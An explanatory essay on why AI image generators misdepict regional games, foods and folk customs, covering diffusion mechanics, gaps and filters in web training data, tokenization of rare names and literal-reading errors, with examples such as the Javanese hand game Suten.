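# Why AI-generated pictures of regional games, folklore and traditions differ from what people remember

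## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what a picture of a tradition has to get right

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's models alone produce more than three billion images a week. Some prompts name a game, legend or custom that belongs to one region, and people who grew up with it may find that the picture doesn't match what they know. Cultural faithfulness is how far a picture shows a tradition as people who know it would recognise it.

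### The elephant, ant, man game

Indonesian children have long decided who goes first with a hand game called "elephant, ant, man" in English, which works like rock-paper-scissors. In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) prompted text-to-image models for pictures of the game as part of CULTIVate, a set of test prompts about social activities in 16 countries. Some of the pictures contained elephants. An elephant picture then scored higher than a more faithful one on CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. Malakouti and colleagues attribute this to keyword matching, since the prompt contains the word "elephant" and the picture contains the animal.

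*Suten Game* (Oktaviani and Kinasih, 2023) describes a hand game played in Pati, Central Java, where it is called Suten, Sut or Gamsit. Two players face each other with closed hands beside their shoulders. One counts to three, and on "three" both put out a hand with one finger extended. The thumb stands for an elephant, the forefinger for a man and the little finger for an ant, so no real elephant takes part. The elephant crushes the man, the man crushes the ant, and the ant kills the elephant by crawling into its ear. If both players show the same finger, they go again.

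A correct picture therefore shows two people, probably children, facing each other at close range, each holding out one hand with a single finger extended. They may well extend the same finger. When two ninth-year pupils played 30 rounds for Oktaviani and Kinasih, 12 were draws, a little more than the 10 that equal chances would give. A fist, a flat palm or two spread fingers would turn the scene into rock-paper-scissors, which is already displacing Suten among children.

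The six models tested in CULTIVate came out between 2023 and 2025, and most have newer successors. The elephants are evidence of a kind of mistake, but they don't show what the best system would draw today.

### From noise to picture

Developers train a text-to-image model on pictures paired with captions. They take a picture, blend in random noise (something like the static on an untuned television), and have a neural network estimate what noise they added. If $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ the noise, the spoiled picture at step $t$ is

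$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that later steps hold less picture and more noise. The network's estimate is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, with $c$ standing for the caption. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise. Nobody tells it what a game is, or that a name can be a figure of speech. It picks up whatever regularities connect captions to pictures, and captions with "elephant" in them presumably go with elephants nearly every time.

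Generation runs this backwards. Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Explainer*, set out the steps for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model:

1. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A text encoder turns the tokens into lists of numbers that will steer the picture. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to link text with images, so the numbers already carry information about how things look.
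3. The program starts from pure random noise.
4. The network estimates the noise, using the prompt's numbers as a guide, and the program removes some of it. This repeats until an image has formed.
5. The program enlarges the result to full resolution.

CLIPScore also rests on CLIP. It isn't very surprising, then, that the score and the picture can go wrong in the same direction.

Two settings affect the outcome. One is guidance strength, which *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as a number, $w$, that acts on every step of the noise removal. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another with an empty prompt (written $\varnothing$), and the program combines them. In the usual convention for Stable Diffusion the formula is

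$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w=7$ the difference it makes is multiplied by seven. Higher values make the picture match the prompt more closely, but only as the encoder and network represent it. If the numbers for "elephant, ant, man" mostly represent an animal, more guidance should produce a more recognizable elephant.

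The other setting is the random seed, which fixes the starting noise. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this behaviour as common to Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Midjourney. One picture with a cultural mistake therefore proves that a model can make that mistake, but gives very little evidence of how often it does. Malakouti and colleagues made ten pictures per prompt with each of three open models, but only one per prompt with each of three commercial models, because of the cost.

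A prompt also leaves most of a picture open. "Elephant, ant, man game in Indonesia" doesn't specify the clothes, the ground or the time of day, but the picture must have all three. The model fills in these details with its defaults.

### A language model in front

Commercial systems have since added a stage before all this, in which a language model can read the prompt, reason about it, rewrite it in more detail or look things up. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a "thinking mode" that can search the live web and, according to the company's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), turn "a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) describes a Google model that draws on images from web search and has an adjustable level of reasoning before it renders anything. According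 to Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, the reasoning stage can include up to two interim images to test composition and logic.

In principle this could keep the elephants out of the picture. A language model that can already describe Suten, or finds a description of it, could replace the name with "two children facing each other, each holding out one finger, no animals". But the research doesn't happen every time. When OpenAI launched its thinking mode, only paying subscribers could get the extended results, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. Developers who use Google's models have to include search as a tool in their request. When Nano Banana 2 came out in February 2026, The Decoder reported that its image search did not work for pictures of people. That could be a serious limit for games and dances, since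 a useful photograph of one nearly always has people in it. Two users can therefore type the same words into the same product and only one of them get a picture based on research.

OpenAI also claims more accurate real-world content for Images 2.5, its September 2026 model, though its announcement gives no figures for local games or customs. The language model still sits on top of a trained image model, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists the training data as filtered material from the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers. The card does not explain how the network builds up a picture, so the noise-removal steps above reliably describe the Stable Diffusion family but are only a rough guide to the newest commercial systems.

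### Six things to get right

The accuracy of a picture of Suten depends almost entirely on the fingers. Most traditions have more parts that can go wrong. Malakouti and colleagues sort the visible details of an activity into setting, objects, attire, interaction and spatial layout. Their instructions for repairing a faulty picture also include removing anything from the wrong historical period, which adds a sixth part. Working from the humanities, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* that gestures, the position of things, the occasion of use and the passage of time all carry cultural meaning, and that tests of AI models too often check only whether the models can name objects.

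1. The objects: tools, food, instruments, boards, masks. Suten needs none, so any prominent object in the picture is a reason for suspicion.
2. The people and their dress: how many take part, of what age and sex, and in what clothes. Models can overdo the costume. Batik, a patterned dyed cloth, heads the list of exaggerated elements that Malakouti and colleagues give for Indonesian celebrations and meals.
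3. The action: what hands and bodies are doing. Small differences count here. A circle of thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States and is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil, as Yadav and colleagues point out. The extended thumb in Suten is open to the same trouble, because a stranger to the game will probably read it as a sign of approval.
4. The arrangement in space: where people stand or sit in relation to each other and to the objects. Suten takes a pair, face to face. A ring of children would suggest hompimpa, a related game for groups.
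5. The place: the building, yard, street or landscape. For Iranian celebrations the exaggerated elements include giant domes and "minarets in every scene", although plenty of Iranian celebrations happen in somebody's living room.
6. The period: the decade or century that clothes, walls, toys and vehicles imply. Prompts often leave the date out, so the default decides it. CULTIVate has no separate score for period.

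Some of these parts matter more than others, and which ones matter most depends on the tradition. Suppose a picture of Suten shows two children in a Javanese yard, correctly dressed and placed, but one holds out a fist and the other a flat palm. Five of the six parts are right, but the children are playing a different game. If the same children were in a Jakarta car park, one showing a thumb and the other a little finger, they would be playing Suten. Any score that averages the parts can miss this, including the alignment measure that Malakouti and colleagues built, which gives equal weight to each of its five components.

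### Whose version counts as correct

A judge can use the list to decide which parts of a picture to check, but still needs a standard for what should be there. At least three such standards are in use.

Documented practice is what a fieldworker, an archive or a reference work has recorded, and its great advantage is that anyone can check it. Good records are also specific to a place. A University of Melbourne collection, for example, files a finger-adding game separately for each school. At one school, two ten-year-old boys begin with both index fingers out and add fingers as they tap each other's hands. The entry for another school, where two girls of eight or nine played, mentions only complicated counting at great speed. The first entry gives enough detail to check a picture against, but the second leaves almost every gesture unspecified.

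The present community's view is what people who belong to the tradition accept today, and researchers usually learn it by asking them. Malakouti and colleagues had two people from the relevant country rate how well each picture showed the activity "in your country". The two often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.15 to 0.62 across the eleven countries. Some of the disagreement may come from raters using a five-point scale differently, but some surely reflects real differences in practice, because a country is large and one custom can have several valid forms. For example, a family meal in Iran may take place at a table or on the floor around a *sofreh*, a cloth spread out for the food.

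One person's memory covers what that person saw and did in one yard in one decade. It is the standard that matters for judging whether a picture looks like that person's childhood, and an archive can't replace it. But people misremember, and even a perfect memory of one yard can't establish what people did in the next village.

Suten shows how the three can differ. In the Pati account, players hold their hands beside their shoulders, and the ant goes into the elephant's ear. In another common telling, players hide their hands behind their heads, and the ant runs up the trunk and tickles the elephant to death. Suppose a man grew up in a village that played the second way, a few valleys from one that played the first way, and the children in his village now use rock-paper-scissors. He asks for a picture of children there deciding who goes first, just before they put out their hands.

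According to the Pati record, the hands should be at the shoulders, but the man wants them behind the head. The children who live there now would expect the fists of rock-paper-scissors and might not recognise either older version. No single picture will satisfy everyone, even though nobody is mistaken, because the fieldworkers described Pati, the man is describing his own childhood, and the children know how they play today. The right version depends on what the picture is for, so it should follow the record in a schoolbook about Pati and the man's memory in his memoir.

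The word "Suten" alone doesn't show which of these he has in mind. Unless the prompt or a search supplies the details, the model will generate whatever its training pictures make most likely, which may be none of the three.

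## What the training pictures contain and what they leave out

Most training pictures come from the public web, along with their accompanying text. The best-documented source is LAION, a family of open collections that pair web images with captions. The caption is usually the image's alt text, a short description that a website's author enters for people who can't see the picture. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that these captions can be very unreliable, because people type them in as placeholders.

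A photograph of Suten can therefore be in the collection without helping a model learn what Suten is. The model can connect the name with the raised fingers only if the picture shows the fingers and the caption includes the name, and a parent who posts such a picture is more likely to write "the cousins at Grandma's".

Commercial developers describe their training data only in broad terms, so nearly all the counts below come from open collections and from models that newer ones have since replaced.

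### Languages and countries

LAION-5B, the largest of these collections, holds 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.3 billion have English captions. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 were trained only on the English part. A picture with an Indonesian caption containing the word "Suten" would have been among the about 3.5 billion pairs left out of their training.

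Shares by country are harder to measure because most web images carry no record of where they were taken. But some users of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, attach map coordinates to their pictures, and researchers have built several standard image collections from the site. For *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched it for the names of every African country and four European countries with matching populations, then counted the pictures with coordinates.

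| European country | Pictures | African country of similar population | Pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 129,518 | Sierra Leone | 7,303 | 18 |
| Finland | 119,901 | Central African Republic | 2,954 | 41 |
| Slovenia | 86,630 | Lesotho | 5,121 | 17 |
| Cyprus | 77,826 | Djibouti | 5,179 | 15 |

The counts rose with population and internet use, but a country's official languages made no measurable difference. For some countries, searching by name also returns mostly pictures from elsewhere. Of the "Chad" pictures with a known location, about 5% came from Chad and more than half came from the United States, where Chad is a man's name.

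A collection can be unbalanced in what it shows of a country as well as in how often the country appears. *REVISE* (2020) presents a program that looks for such imbalances. It found the tag "mosque" heavily overrepresented among pictures from Iran in YFCC100M, a very large Flickr collection. This may partly reflect the number of mosques in Iran, but it is also consistent with the surplus domes and minarets in generated pictures of Iranian celebrations. If mosques make up a large part of a model's training pictures of Iran, the model may add one to the background of an Iranian party.

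### Who held the camera

Naggita and colleagues also compared where each picture was taken with the home location the photographer gave on Flickr. In a sample of 2,000 pictures per country, foreigners took about 2.7 pictures for every one by a local in Sierra Leone, and about 0.7 in Switzerland. But in the full set, foreigners took more pictures than locals in both countries, by 4.3 to one in Sierra Leone and 1.4 to one in Switzerland. These figures probably overstate the share of pictures taken by people unfamiliar with the country, because an emigrant who flies home and photographs a family wedding would count as a foreigner.

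Researchers have cited a figure that tourists took about 47% of the YFCC100M pictures from underrepresented countries. It is unclear how anyone arrived at that number, and it can only be an estimate, because the collection doesn't record who was on holiday. *REVISE* sorts the pictures into local, tourist and unknown by the language of the caption and the content of the tags, and calls this "an imperfect proxy". For example, an Indonesian who writes captions in English to reach more people could be mistaken for a visitor. The analysis still suggests that tourists took a larger share of the pictures in underrepresented countries, since many countries with few pictures also have a high share of captions in a language that isn't their own.

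Some evidence suggests that it doesn't matter who took the picture. *REVISE* used visual models to compare pictures taken by locals and tourists, and found no notable difference in how the two groups portrayed a country. Naggita and colleagues paid people to label 16,000 pictures and found the African and European ones much alike, with about 90% showing public places and nearly 80% taken outdoors.

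These tests are coarse, though. A dance that a troupe performs for visitors and a dance at a village wedding are both public and outdoors, so a program that sorts pictures by general appearance may not separate them. Someone who knows the dance would immediately see the difference. Tourists also tend to arrive for the performance and miss the twenty minutes beforehand, when the children decide who goes first. The labels do clearly show how little home life gets onto Flickr, in Europe as well as in Africa.

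### What the filters remove

Developers filter the picture-caption pairs they collect before training, often starting by keeping only those with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured what models lose as a result by training them on three versions of one web collection: the English pairs alone, the worldwide pairs in their original languages, and the worldwide pairs with all captions machine-translated into English. Each model was trained on 10 billion pairs, so the worldwide versions had no advantage in quantity.

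These were recognition models, which match pictures with words and don't draw anything. They are still relevant because Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model of the same type. The picture generator will have trouble making a distinction that the encoder never learned.

Models trained only on English data correctly named 43.8% of the landmarks in a test of 884 from 84 countries, while models trained on worldwide, translated data named 49.5%. Some mistakes involved confusing one landmark with another. For example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, which looks similar.

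On ImageNet, a standard recognition test whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, the order reversed, with English-only data scoring 70.4% and worldwide data 68.2%. This partly explains why the filter became normal practice. A developer who chooses training data by its ImageNet score will discard the pictures that help with Tehran, because discarding them raises the score.

The gains were much smaller for everyday things than for landmarks. Accuracy on household objects from 63 countries rose by only 1.4 percentage points, although poorer households gained more than richer ones. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on a set of concepts that native speakers of five languages had chosen as typical of their cultures. Most of this gain came from Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin, with little change for Tamil and Swahili. Dropping the English filter only brings back pictures that somebody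 took, captioned and put online, so it does little for a custom that hardly anyone has photographed. Village games are probably closer to the household objects than to the landmarks.

The order of training also mattered. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English-only data could match the English-only models on the Western tests and still do better on the other tests. English-only models that got worldwide data at the end did not catch up.

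Some filters keep only pictures that look attractive. The 24 image generators that Udandarao and colleagues tested were trained on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION that a scoring program rated attractive. A dim, tilted snapshot of children in a yard seems unlikely to pass, but how many pictures of folk practice such filters remove is an open question.

### How rarity becomes error

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five collections. They took the concepts from existing test sets, and counted a picture only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging program also found it in the image. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, of which ten were recognition models and 24 were image generators. If $f$ is the number of pictures of a concept, the average result was close to

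$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and test. Each tenfold increase in pictures adds the same amount, $b$, to the score. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million.

The pattern held when the researchers removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures, so near-copies don't explain it. The main results for the generators used an automatic score for how attractive a picture looks, which is different from how faithfully it shows a culture. Scores for how well the picture matched the prompt, and human ratings, showed similar trends.

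More than two-thirds of the concepts were at the low end of this curve, almost absent from the collections relative to their size. These many rare concepts are called the long tail. The tail was largely the same across the collections, even though different teams had gathered and cleaned them in different ways, so a developer can't expect to fix the problem by switching from one web collection to another.

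Udandarao and colleagues tested models on 290 of the rarest concepts. Recognition models scored up to 20 points lower on them than on ImageNet, although the more capable models were narrowing the gap. Three image generators, including SDXL, drew the wrong thing for a bird called the chuck-will's-widow and seemed not to have learned what an ocarina, a small wind instrument, is. They also got activities wrong, such as cricket bowling and pizza tossing. Cricket has an enormous following, so if bowling is rare enough in the data to cause errors, generators are much less likely to draw a hand game from Central Java correctly.

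Verma and colleagues asked how many pictures of a subject a model needs before it can produce a recognizable likeness. The ideal experiment would train many models, each with a different number of pictures of one subject, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million, so they used existing models instead. They took four sets of 400 subjects, from obscure to famous, and had Stable Diffusion make 1,000 pictures of each subject. They then measured how closely these resembled real pictures of the subject and looked for the number of training pictures at which the resemblance jumped.

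| Subjects | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities' faces | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians' faces | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

When 15 people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgments of who was recognizable matched the threshold's prediction 82.5% of the time.

The exceptions suggest that some pictures of a subject are more useful than others, though the method treats them all equally. The collection had 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, a minor celebrity. That was well over the threshold, but the model couldn't reproduce her face. She was alone in only six of them. Verma and colleagues suspect that when several people share a picture, the model has trouble matching the name to the right person. Politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, and they also had the lower threshold.

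This is a problem for games and customs. A single close-up can show a whole face, and a painting's style is visible throughout the picture. A picture of a game has to include at least two people, along with a yard, some onlookers and perhaps a dog, and captions rarely make clear which parts belong to the game. A model could well need more pictures for a game than for anything in the table, though nobody has established this for these models.

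### A festival and a village game

Holi is the Indian spring festival at which people throw coloured powder. Suppose a collection has 200,000 pictures with "Holi" in the caption and 40 with "Suten". Both numbers are invented, but Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 pictures for Van Gogh. They also found that, on average, only 60% of the pictures whose caption named a subject showed it. If the same holds here, 120,000 of the pictures show Holi and 24 show Suten.

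Twenty-four pictures is below every threshold in the table. Holi has 5,000 times as many, which puts it 3.7$b$ ahead on the logarithmic curve.

The pictures also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Nearly every photograph of Holi shows the powder that identifies the scene as Holi, on faces, on clothes and in the air. The detail that matters in Suten is three or four centimetres of finger, visible for about a second, and perhaps eight of the 24 pictures show it. The rest show children standing about in a yard, which is what a model trained on them would learn to draw.

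The name in the caption also matters, because pictures captioned "Sut" or "Gamsit" may not help the model draw "Suten". Verma and colleagues found that the model drew the actress Thandiwe Newton well even though it had only 172 pictures under that name. It had another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder turned the two spellings into almost the same numbers, so the model could use both sets of pictures. "Suten" and "Gamsit" are much less alike, and an encoder trained on very few examples of either word is probably less likely to give them similar numbers.

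The same curve gives some hope for rare customs, because they need few new pictures to move up it. Moving Suten up by one step of $b$ would take 216 more good pictures, which is a few afternoons' work at a few schools. The same step for Holi would take more than a million. The Suten pictures would have to come from different places, because two hundred from one schoolyard would mostly teach the model what that schoolyard looks like. The harder part is getting people to take the pictures, label them and put them where a developer will find them.

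### Thin records in rich countries

Folk practice only partly fits the division that the Flickr counts might suggest, between a well-photographed rich North and a neglected poor South. Switzerland's 129,518 pictures don't help an image generator depict a Swiss children's game if nobody photographed it.

Folk practices may go unphotographed for several reasons. Much of folk practice is oral, and a photograph of someone reciting a counting rhyme or telling a ghost story doesn't record the words. Much of it also seems too ordinary to photograph, such as a game played in the yard every day. Some customs happen on only one night a year, in the dark. A great deal of what people remember is also older than the phone camera. Naggita and colleagues' Flickr pictures date from 2004 onwards, with a peak for most countries between 2010 and 2014. A game that died out in the 1970s can be online only if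 somebody photographed it on film, kept the print, scanned it and wrote the name of the game underneath.

Central Europe is a good place to test the division because it is wealthy by world standards and has a large body of documented folk art. But *Homogenised Heritage* (2025), a special issue of the design journal *Disegno*, notes in its introduction that institutions in formerly communist countries have digitised less of their material and made it harder to access.

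In that issue, Iványi-Bitter, Bacsi and Szakács tested four open models: SDXL, two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and Flux Schnell. The models generated pictures of buildings, artworks and folk art from ten cultures, and people who knew the cultures rated the results from 1 to 7. The Hungarian pictures averaged 4.22 for technical quality and 1.92 for cultural fit. The models tended to turn named objects into generic ones. A *guba* (a traditional coat) or a Miska jug lost the features that identify it, and embroidery became a pleasant floral pattern with no identifiable origin.

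The researchers split the cultures into two groups by how much digital material exists about them. Hungary was grouped with Bangladesh and Thailand, and the other group was the United States, France, Germany, Switzerland and Australia. The second group scored higher on everything, most of all on accuracy of style. This is suggestive, but the comparison pools Hungary with two Asian countries, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is Hungary's. The article also gives Hungarian cultural-fit averages for each model that run from 2.49 to 2.78, which is inconsistent with an overall average of 1.92. Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 to 0.29. The finding that the pictures look better than they fit the culture is probably sound, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

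In the same issue, Janda studied North Bohemia, a Czech region with few postcard views. Its landscape is made up of mines, housing estates and rows of lock-up garages. When people do photograph such places, Janda writes, they often use labels like "abandoned" or "Eastern Europe", which don't connect the picture to the specific place. Janda gave four newer models 13 plain prompts for everyday scenes, most of them set in the 1990s, such as a courtyard with laundry, a bench and a metal playground. Each model made two pictures per prompt. Janda scored every picture from 0 to 2 on eight kinds of distortion, including lost local signs, missing clutter, cleaned-up infrastructure and a tourist-brochure look, for a possible total of 16.

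Midjourney v7 averaged 7.50, FLUX.2 Max averaged 3.85, and GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro both averaged 2.38. Midjourney made the courtyard look like a postcard and filled shop signs with invented letters. Nano Banana Pro's garages had stacks of old tyres and readable Czech notices, including one forbidding entry. One person scored all the pictures, 26 per model, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Midjourney and the rest is large.

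Missing pictures alone don't easily explain that distance. All four developers presumably had access to much the same web, and at least two of their models could produce a convincing North Bohemian garage. Midjourney's lowest score was for style, where it produced art photography instead of the plain documentary look Janda had asked for. A bias in style may therefore explain some of the omissions. The model may have been trained on pictures of laundry and patched asphalt and still have a strong tendency to leave them out. Janda nonetheless expects more local training pictures to help with signs and building types, which is compatible with this explanation.

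Keszeg, also in *Homogenised Heritage*, found differences between neighbouring countries. When prompted for women in folk dress, Midjourney gave Romanian women an "orientalised" look, while Austrian and Czech women came out lighter-skinned and closer to Western European fashion imagery. The contrast was much weaker in contemporary dress. The word "folk" seems to have triggered a stereotype that varied by country. Keszeg offers this as a first look, without a systematic count.

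The evidence suggests that pictures leave out parts of local life in both the North and the South, but more so in the South. On Flickr, African countries have far fewer pictures than European countries of the same size, and outsiders took a larger share of them. But within any country, public, scenic and recent subjects are better represented, so a Czech garage colony or a Hungarian coat can be missing just as a Javanese hand game can.

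### Generated pictures in the collections

Future collections will contain AI-generated pictures. OpenAI's models alone produce as many pictures in two weeks as LAION-5B contains. Most presumably stay in private chats, but some end up on blogs, shop pages and social media, with captions that name what the user asked for.

Rare subjects are the most vulnerable to this. Real pictures of Holi would far outnumber a few thousand generated ones. But a single website with 50 generated illustrations of "Suten", including some with elephants, would outnumber the 24 real pictures in the example above by two to one. A model would also learn more easily from these illustrations than from the snapshots, even where the illustrations are wrong, because each has a clear subject and the word "Suten" in its caption.

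Adding more generated pictures doesn't alone solve the problem of rare concepts, either. Udandarao and colleagues studied recognition models trained entirely on 30 million generated pictures and captions, and the models' performance still depended on how often each concept occurred.

Faulty illustrations can return to a model faster through search than through retraining. Nano Banana 2 has image search, so it could use a faulty illustration as a reference on the day somebody posts it. Search can also give human judges faulty references. In the Hungarian test, the two reference images that raters saw beside each prompt came from search engines.

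No one knows how far any of this has already happened to particular games, legends or customs. Developers can try to screen out generated pictures, but for a little-known custom they would also need someone who can tell when a picture is wrong.

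## How an unfamiliar local name turns into a picture of something else

A text-to-image model draws something even when a prompt contains a name that was rare in its training data. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on 300 items from 64 countries. One was kiping, a brightly coloured, leaf-shaped wafer from the Philippines made of glutinous rice. When asked for kiping, FLUX.1 drew a cartoon cat holding a sprayer. People from the Philippines rated how likely they were to find the pictured item in their country, and the average was 1.34 on a scale from 1 to 5.

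Rege and colleagues don't trace the cause, but the way text encoders handle rare words suggests how such a thing can happen.

### From a name to fragments

A text encoder has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. To build it, developers usually start with single letters, find the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, join it into a new token, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, while the encoder has to assemble rare words from several.

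The method comes from machine translation, where *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) used it to handle words outside a system's vocabulary. It didn't always work. One system with too few examples of "asinine" translated "asinine situation" into German as "Asinin-Situation". A German reader would see that something had gone wrong with the word, but an image generator that fails in the same way produces a finished picture of something else.

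Suppose FLUX.1 splits "kiping" into "kip" and "ing". It looks up a list of numbers for each piece, and the encoder's layers combine the two lists. Training adjusts this combination over thousands of examples for a common word, but it included hardly any examples of "kiping", so the result depends mostly on what the encoder learned about "kip" and "ing" from other words. In English, "ing" usually ends a verb, so the combined numbers may resemble those for somebody doing something. That would fit a cartoon cat using a sprayer, but it is only a guess. The real split may be different, and another random seed might not have produced a cat.

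The encoder also loses the spelling inside each piece, because each piece becomes an identification number that carries no information about its letters (*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, 2022). Two spellings of a name can therefore become unrelated numbers, and two unrelated words can share a piece. Banku, for example, is a Ghanaian food, a soft ball of fermented maize and cassava dough. Given only the name, a model in Rege and colleagues' test drew a bank. If the model's vocabulary splits "banku" into "bank" and "u", the first piece is the same as the one for the English word "bank".

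People often spell names from other scripts in several ways in Latin letters. Each spelling may split into different fragments, which spreads the few training pictures across them. Transliteration can also remove a clue to the name's culture. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) found that CLIP's text encoder groups characters by script, and that non-Latin characters in a prompt pull the picture towards the culture associated with them. A Korean name in Korean letters might therefore bring something Korean into the picture, even if the model has never learned what the name means. The effect depends on the encoder, since a multilingual version of CLIP showed no significant bias of this kind.

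Translating the name instead can change what it refers to. *CRAFT* (2025), which describes retraining the Kandinsky 3.1 model on Russian culture, lists translation among the problems that remained. Its examples include pirozhki, small filled buns, which become "pies" in English.

### Four kinds of error

In a literal reading, the model draws what the words of a name mean elsewhere, as with the elephants in pictures of "elephant, ant, man". *Pabellón criollo* is a Venezuelan dish of beef, rice and black beans, but *pabellón* also means "pavilion", and a model drew a pavilion. The Festival de la Primavera, or Spring Festival, in Trujillo, Peru, is mainly a parade with carriages and flowers. FLUX.1 drew a hilly spring landscape, and a Peruvian rater pointed out that the coast there is dry and rather flat. Sometimes the model draws only part of the name. A *hardangerbunad* is the folk dress of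 Hardanger, a fjord district in Norway, but the picture showed mountains and fjords and no dress.

A model can also draw a more famous thing that has a similar name or is of a similar kind. Takht-e Fulad is a historic cemetery in Isfahan. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew it as a carved stone monument that one Iranian rater found closer to Takht-e Jamshid, the ruins also known as Persepolis. The picture had none of the blue tiles typical of Isfahan. The two names begin with the same word, and Persepolis is surely photographed more. Similarly, one model drew pallanguzhi, a South Indian game of seeds and pits, as checkers.

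Blending mixes a tradition with those of neighbouring or similar-looking cultures. For Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival, FLUX.1 drew a woman in roughly Korean dress with a Chinese hairstyle, among red lanterns and Chinese-looking buildings. Korean raters gave the picture an average of 1.67 out of 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an AI model that Rege and colleagues also tried as a judge, scored it 5, with a comment praising the Korean dress. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a woman who looked Asian to the Finnish raters, wearing headwear of the Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe. The hat was too wide and had fur on top, where the raters said it doesn't belong.

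The remaining kind is a generic scene with no local marks, which is easy to overlook because it may contain nothing out of place. An item whose German name means "Twelve Articles of Faith" came out as a forest seen from above. It scored 4.7 out of 5 because the raters, who didn't know the item, thought the forest could be in their country. A picture of entirely the wrong thing can therefore score high on this question. One Norwegian gave a picture of fjords a 5 while noting that it contained no bunad.

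Some errors fit none of these groups. A human reader would see no link between the word "kiping" and a cat, or between "jalangkote", an Indonesian food, and the stone building that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew for it. The models may be interpreting fragments of the names literally, but nobody has shown this. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) also found different characteristic errors in each of five models. GPT-Image-1, the newest of the five, had the most pictures judged appropriate.

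### Literal reading in newer models

More recent systems still draw words that should only describe something else. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, collected 1,930 prompts with figures of speech in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. One is "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up." A correct picture shows an oddly shaped island and no dragon. If $C$ is the set of things that a prompt mentions, a picture contains the error when

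$$\exists\, c \in C:\ \neg O(c) \wedge G(c)$$

where $O(c)$ means that $c$ belongs in the scene as an object, and $G(c)$ means that a viewer can recognise $c$ in the picture. The dragon fails the first condition and should fail the second.

Five models each made one picture for 193 of the prompts. GPT-5.5 then answered four multiple-choice questions about each picture, scored from 0 to 3. The table gives the results for the question about whether the model avoided drawing the comparison as an object.

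| Model | Full marks (3) | Poor marks (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 31.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 33.2% | 61.1% |
| Grok Imagine | 35.8% | 53.4% |
| DALL-E 3 | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| DALL-E 2 | 32.3% | 60.9% |

On the other three questions, about the subject, the coherence of the scene and the meaning of the figure of speech, each model got full marks for roughly 70% or more of its pictures. GPT-Image-2 did no better than DALL-E 2, from 2022, at keeping the comparison out of the picture, so four years of progress in image quality seem to have done little for this problem. Errors by the AI judge probably don't explain this, since its total scores for 30 pictures correlated at 0.94 with the average ratings of 12 people.

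A check that only looks for the things a prompt mentions will miss the error. Ma and colleagues ran such a check on 200 of the pictures, and 168 got a perfect score. The check's scores barely correlated with those from the four questions (−0.04). CLIPScore had the same flaw when it gave high scores to the elephants.

They also tried a repair in which a language model, before the image is generated, identifies which thing is the subject and which is only a comparison, then adds instructions to keep the comparison out of the scene. The average total score rose from 78.7 to 86.6 out of 100, and the score for keeping the comparison out rose by 1.08 points on its three-point scale. A general warning against unsupported content had practically no effect on how well the comparison was kept out.

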